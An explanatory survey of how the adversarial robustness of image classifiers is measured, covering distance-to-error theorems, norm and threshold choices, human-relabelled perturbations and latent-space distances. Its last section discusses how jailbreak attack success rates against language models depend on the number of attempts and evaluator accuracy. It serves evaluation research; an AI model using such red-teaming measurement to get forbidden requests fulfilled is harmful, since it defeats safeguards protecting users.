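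The distance to the nearest error is an even weaker guide to accuracy under disturbances that don't resemble Gaussian noise. Adversarial training moved errors further away for the CIFAR-10 network, but under the most severe loss of contrast in a standard set of image corruptions, that network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

### Error rate and average distance on two spheres

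A related theorem links ρ to the ordinary error rate on unperturbed inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as "Adversarial Spheres". Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to determine which sphere the point is on.

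Their theorem states that if a network mislabels a share e of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

q(1 − e) / √n.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for spheres. For a given e, the average distance to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap with share e begins about q(1 − e)/√n from the equator. Most points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the equator and are therefore close to the cap.

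With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million. By comparison, when Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

They then trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five sizes of training set, and measured each at several stages of training. The average distance to an error was always close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. Some networks appeared slightly better than the maximum because the distances came from PGD, which can miss the nearest error. In a separate experiment, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but PGD still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18.

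The theorem doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable, because a network without errors has none. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, until it separated the spheres perfectly. With only a million training points, the same kind of network had an estimated error rate below one in ten billion, but its boundary was wrong along more than half of its 500 axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) claims that a different method gives an almost perfect and robust classifier for this task from a modest amount of data.

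For real images the bound fails, as Gilmer and colleagues show with two hypothetical error sets for MNIST, both half-spaces. The table compares them with a convolutional network that they trained:

| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the direction in which the images vary most | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space along a direction in which they vary little | 0.01% | 0.084 |
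| Trained convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |

The second half-space contains a hundredth as many images as the first but is almost 80 times closer on average. A sphere extends equally in all directions, while the MNIST images spread widely in a few directions and hardly at all in others. The error rate therefore doesn't determine the average distance, and the trained network could be several times more robust without making fewer mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and considers it unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

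### A measure-geometric theory

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, replaces the sphere with the general assumption that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all images. The theory's "escape energy" is the size of the smallest perturbation that takes an input to the boundary along a permitted path. It equals ρ if all paths are permitted and the size is measured by a norm. The "vulnerable mass" at a threshold is the adversarial frequency.

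One theorem describes how this frequency grows when the threshold rises from ε to ε + t. For small t, each region of the data surface adds new failures in proportion to t^γ, where

γ = (m − d) / β.

Here m is the dimension of the data surface, d is the number of directions in which ρ is constant, and β describes how ρ increases in the remaining directions. If ρ rises steadily in one direction and is constant in all others, γ is 1, and doubling t doubles the number of new failures. With γ = 3, doubling t would multiply that number by eight.

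This theorem follows largely from its assumptions. Huang assumes that ρ follows a power law near each threshold and that the data have a bounded density, and the growth law then follows from the volume of the region. The law applies to almost every threshold, but a robustness curve, like any cumulative distribution, already has a finite slope at almost every point, which rules out exponents below 1 there. For a ReLU network, ρ should vary smoothly except at creases, so the exponent should be 1 at almost every threshold, and the theorem adds little to the fact that the robustness curve has a slope. The law also describes only adversarial frequency and doesn't relate ρ to the share of errors.

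## The choice of norm and threshold

A robustness curve removes the need to choose a threshold, but its horizontal axis still requires a norm. In some applications the norm has a clear meaning. For example, Cheng and colleagues use the ℓ1 norm to add up sensor errors. The meaning is usually less clear for pictures, because a norm measures how much the pixel values change, while users care whether the picture still shows the same thing.

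### Converting between norms

For a change to n pixel values, the ℓ2 length is at least the ℓ∞ size and at most √n times as large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55. The table gives the size of three changes in each norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8 brightness steps | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Every value by 2.3 steps | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
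| One value by 127.5 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual CIFAR-10 thresholds are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. The first change in the table meets the ℓ∞ limit but is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The third meets the ℓ2 limit but is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so the leaderboard's higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 doesn't show that ℓ2 attacks are easier to resist.

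The nearest adversarial distances in the two norms obey the same limits:

ρ∞ ≤ ρ₂ ≤ √n · ρ∞.

A proof of robustness up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm guarantees robustness only up to 0.031 in the ℓ2 norm. A proof up to 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm guarantees robustness only up to 2.3/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Rankings that depend on the norm

Changing the norm can reverse a robustness ranking, even for linear classifiers. Suppose one classifier of 100-pixel images relies on a single pixel and another weighs all 100 equally, and their boundaries lie at ℓ2 distances of 0.3 and 0.6 from an image. An attacker has to change the one relevant pixel by 0.3 to cross the first boundary, but can cross the second by changing every pixel by 0.06. The second classifier is twice as robust under ℓ2 but only a fifth as robust under ℓ∞.

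Risse and colleagues prove that switching between these norms only stretches a linear classifier's robustness curve horizontally, by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. Two classifiers' curves may therefore cross under one norm but not under another.

They also report that two CIFAR-10 networks swapped order when both the norm and the threshold changed. One was trained with maximum margin regularisation (MMR) combined with adversarial training against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1. The other was trained with MMR-UNIV, which targets several norms at once. The first had fewer failures at an ℓ∞ threshold of 2/255, and the second had fewer at an ℓ2 threshold of 0.1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, because their order also changes with the threshold under ℓ2 alone.

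Kotyan and Vargas (2019) provide clearer evidence in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* by comparing ℓ∞ with ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes. The table shows the share of 100 CIFAR-10 images for which their attacks succeeded. CapsNet is an architecture that groups its units into "capsules".

| Network | Up to 10 pixels | All values, up to 3 steps | All values, up to 10 steps |
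|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 85% | 71% | 83% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 86% | 12% | 57% |
| CapsNet | 57% | 34% | 97% |

CapsNet is the most robust of the three networks when ten pixels change, but the least robust when all values can change by up to 10 steps. Adversarial training on ℓ∞ examples greatly reduced failures under ℓ∞ but gave no protection against changes to ten pixels. These differences are well beyond sampling error, even with 100 images.

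The ranking of networks also changes with the norm when the comparison covers the whole curve. By the area each curve defines, CapsNet ranks first of seven undefended networks under ℓ0 but fourth under ℓ∞. Two norms can also give similar totals when different images fail. The ordinary ResNet's figures for 10 pixels and 10 steps differ by only 2 points, but about 17% of the images failed under just one of the two kinds of change.

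However, the attacks used only the networks' outputs and missed many adversarial examples. They fooled the ordinary ResNet on 83% of images within 10 steps, whereas stronger attacks reduce undefended CIFAR-10 networks to zero accuracy within 8 steps. The search algorithm also mattered, since a different one fooled CapsNet on only 23% of images within 10 steps, instead of 97%. The ranking of these networks probably does depend on the norm, but some of the difference may come from the searches.

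Kotyan and Vargas recommend testing under both ℓ0 and ℓ∞ and avoiding ℓ1 and ℓ2. They argue that a small total change can make a picture unrecognisable if it falls on the wrong pixels, and they show an example with an ℓ2 length of 356 on the 0–255 scale. That is 1.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, almost three times the usual threshold, so the example is a better argument against large ℓ2 thresholds than against the ℓ2 norm. Changes within ℓ0 and ℓ∞ limits can also alter what a picture shows.

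### How large a threshold the data allow

Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for the usual thresholds. They suggest comparing a threshold with the *inter-class distance*, the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different label. If two differently labelled images are a distance d apart, the picture halfway between them is within d/2 of both. A classifier can give that picture only one label, so it can't be both correct and robust on the two images once the threshold reaches d/2. (Risse and colleagues put this limit at d, which is twice too high.)

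The table gives the smallest distances they found among 10,000 images from each data set, with the resulting ℓ∞ limit in brightness steps:

| Data set | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Limit on the ℓ∞ threshold | Smallest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112 steps | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34 steps | 3.61 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9 steps | 0.90 |

A threshold that suits one data set may be too large for another. The limit for each data set is half the distance between its closest pair of images. An ℓ2 threshold of 0.5 is well below this limit for CIFAR-10 but above it for traffic signs, where the limit is 0.45. Because the limit depends only on the closest pair, a threshold slightly above it may rule out robustness for very few images.

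A threshold below the limit can still be too large. Risse and colleagues consider an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3 reasonable for MNIST because its images lie far apart. But the data set contains only a tiny fraction of the pictures that people would recognise as digits, and some of the others may lie much closer.

### Perturbations that change the true class

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits within fixed limits so that people would see a different digit. A program produced 100 pictures for each limit, and one of the researchers made others by hand. Forty people labelled the pictures, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit.

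| Limit on the change | Made by | Pictures that became another digit |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | hand | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | program | 55% |

Researchers have tested MNIST networks with both ℓ∞ limits as thresholds. If a network still gives one of these successful pictures the original label, standard tests count the network as robust, even though that label is now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call such a picture an *invariance adversarial example*.

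One network in the study was proven to be 87% accurate under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures at that limit, it gave the original label for 96% but matched people's labels for only 63%. On the hand-made pictures, it matched people's labels for 12%. These figures equal the shares of pictures that had not become another digit, as expected for a network that almost never changes its label. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change to the picture has made that label wrong.

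Robust networks did worse on these pictures than an ordinary one. Among the pictures that people relabelled at a limit of 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label for 33%, while a network adversarially trained for that limit never did. The comparison uses few pictures, because most changes at 0.3 didn't alter the digit.

A norm ranks changes to an image differently from the way people do. Suppose that changing a few strokes of a 3 by 0.3 turns it into an 8, while brightening the whole background by 0.5 leaves it a 3. A network that is robust only up to 0.2 may mislabel the brightened 3, but one that is robust up to 0.5 must mislabel the 8, so no threshold rules out both errors.

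Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that never conflicts with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task. Under such a distance, every picture would be closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, so one could classify any picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Increasing ρ(x), the distance from an input x to the nearest input that the network labels differently, is an improvement only up to ε\*(x), the distance from x to the nearest picture that truly belongs to another class. If ρ(x) exceeds ε\*(x), the network gives that picture the wrong label. This limit differs between inputs, and nobody knows it exactly. Every measure that treats a larger distance as better is affected, so a high mean minimum distance or robustness margin can partly reflect such mistakes.

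Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image data set on which networks could withstand large changes. They cite evidence that the problem also affects CIFAR-10, where ℓ∞ changes of 25 steps can reliably mislead people and changes of 32 steps can turn one class into another. Robust accuracies for CIFAR-10 at 32 steps are therefore hard to interpret, and even the 20 steps that Bastani and colleagues used may be too many for some images.

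### Human labels at the usual CIFAR-10 threshold

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same problem at 8/255. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, then examined the 2,629 attacked images that it mislabelled. Three team members and GPT-4 classified each image. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

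By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. For 39% of them, most people chose the same wrong label as the network, which suggests that the attack made the image resemble another class. The others no longer showed any object clearly.

If people correctly labeled all the attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with network size and training data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. The agreement is suggestive but may be partly coincidence, because the prediction extends far beyond the networks they trained.

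Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the figure, because the study checked only images that the network had mislabelled. Some of the 7,371 images counted as correct may also have changed class, and the network's labels for those would be wrong.

The estimate of 727 is also uncertain. There were few raters, and three of them also wrote the study. On average, people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. Some "invalid" images may therefore have been hard to recognise before the attack. Even so, many of the failures at 8/255 seem to come from the threshold rather than the network, and a robust accuracy of 100% is probably the wrong target.

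### Distance in a generative model's latent space

Buzhinsky and colleagues measure distances between a generative model's *latent vectors* instead of between pixels. A latent vector is a list of numbers that the model's generator turns into a picture. Small changes to this vector tend to alter features such as a person's expression rather than individual pixels. Each class has its own generator, so every picture from the "male" generator, for example, should show a man. In principle, this prevents a perturbation from changing the true class.

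They measure the distance for one picture as follows:

1. Find a latent vector l that reproduces a real picture, or draw one at random.
2. Shrink it to l/√(1 + s²), where s is a chosen noise level.
3. Search for the shortest change Δ to the shrunken vector that makes the classifier mislabel the generated picture.
4. Record the ℓ2 length of Δ divided by √m, where m is the number of values in the vector.

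Buzhinsky and colleagues report the average of these distances, the latent counterpart of the mean minimum distance. Instead of adversarial frequency, they report its complement, the share of pictures whose distance exceeds a chosen limit.

The shrinking step keeps the pictures plausible. The values in a typical latent vector follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Adding noise with standard deviation s raises the variance to 1 + s², and dividing by √(1 + s²) brings it back to 1. The normal distribution is also a reason to choose the ℓ2 norm. Longer noise vectors are less likely, so limiting the length of Δ limits how improbable the change can be.

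The table shows results for networks that predict a person's gender from a photograph, with s = 1. "Augmented" training adds ordinary variations of the photographs. The pixel distance is the average root-mean-square change per pixel value.

| Training | Accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent distance | Share with latent distance above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0907 | 25.7% |
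| Ordinary, one round only | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0757 | 16.2% |
| Augmented | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0845 | 22.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0837 | 22.8% |
| Augmented, with noise | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0739 | 15.7% |

Training on noise more than tripled the pixel distance but slightly reduced the latent distance, which rises and falls with ordinary accuracy. Buzhinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern for networks that distinguish bedrooms from churches. On MNIST, however, the two distances were positively correlated. The evidence is limited to five small networks per data set, but it suggests that robustness to small pixel changes may contribute little to robustness against natural variation.

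The results also depend on the generator. With s = 0.5, about half of the smallest harmful changes to the face pictures produced visible artefacts, so the classifier may have failed because the generated picture was poor. On MNIST, the changes were so large that they left the region the generators were trained on. Randomly generated faces also had smaller latent distances than reconstructions of real ones (for the ordinary network, 0.068 compared with 0.091). Different generators use different latent spaces, so their distances are not comparable.

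For some systems, a physical description of the scene could replace the learned latent space. Dreossi and colleagues define robustness in a way that allows any distance function, such as one that compares the positions of objects in a scene that a program then renders. An input can count as adversarial if it makes the whole system violate a requirement, such as avoiding a collision, instead of just changing a label. This makes both the distance and the failure meaningful to engineers, but it requires a realistic simulation.

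### International standards

International standards define robustness much more broadly than these measures do. A survey by Wang and colleagues reports that ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021, on evaluating the robustness of neural networks, adopts the general definition for AI systems, which defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. A 2022 draft standard on the quality of AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, replaces "ability" with "degree", which implies that robustness should be measurable.

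No network can meet such a definition literally, since a large enough change defeats all of them. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2 therefore restricts the definition to a *domain*, the set of possible inputs to a network as characterised by attributes of its environment. For image classifiers, these attributes could be the expected lighting and weather.

These definitions don't specify a norm, a threshold or which measure is required, so two suppliers could both follow them and report figures that can't be compared. Wang and colleagues list standardised certification procedures and benchmarks among the field's open problems.

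### Attack success rates for language models

For language models, the closest equivalent of adversarial frequency is the *attack success rate*, usually the share of forbidden requests that testers can get a model to fulfil. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between prompts, so ρ and ε have no obvious counterpart.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that differences between success rates often do not show which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Some comparisons use rates that measure different things, while others use inaccurate measurements of the same behaviour. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies this distinction within a single benchmark, separating the number of attempts and how testers combine them from the accuracy of the evaluator that judges the answers.

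Suppose each attempt at a forbidden request has an independent 5% chance of success. A test with one attempt per request gives a success rate of 5%. A test that allows 20 attempts and counts a request as fulfilled if any of them works gives 64%. Both figures are correct, but the same model looks far safer in the first test than in the second.

An inaccurate evaluator causes a different error, which agreeing on the number of attempts would not correct. If it recognises every real success but also counts 10% of failed attempts as successes, the measured single-attempt success rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. With a reliable evaluator, testers could plot the success rate against the number of attempts, much as a robustness curve plots failures against ε, although the horizontal axis would measure the attacker's effort rather than how far the prompt had changed.
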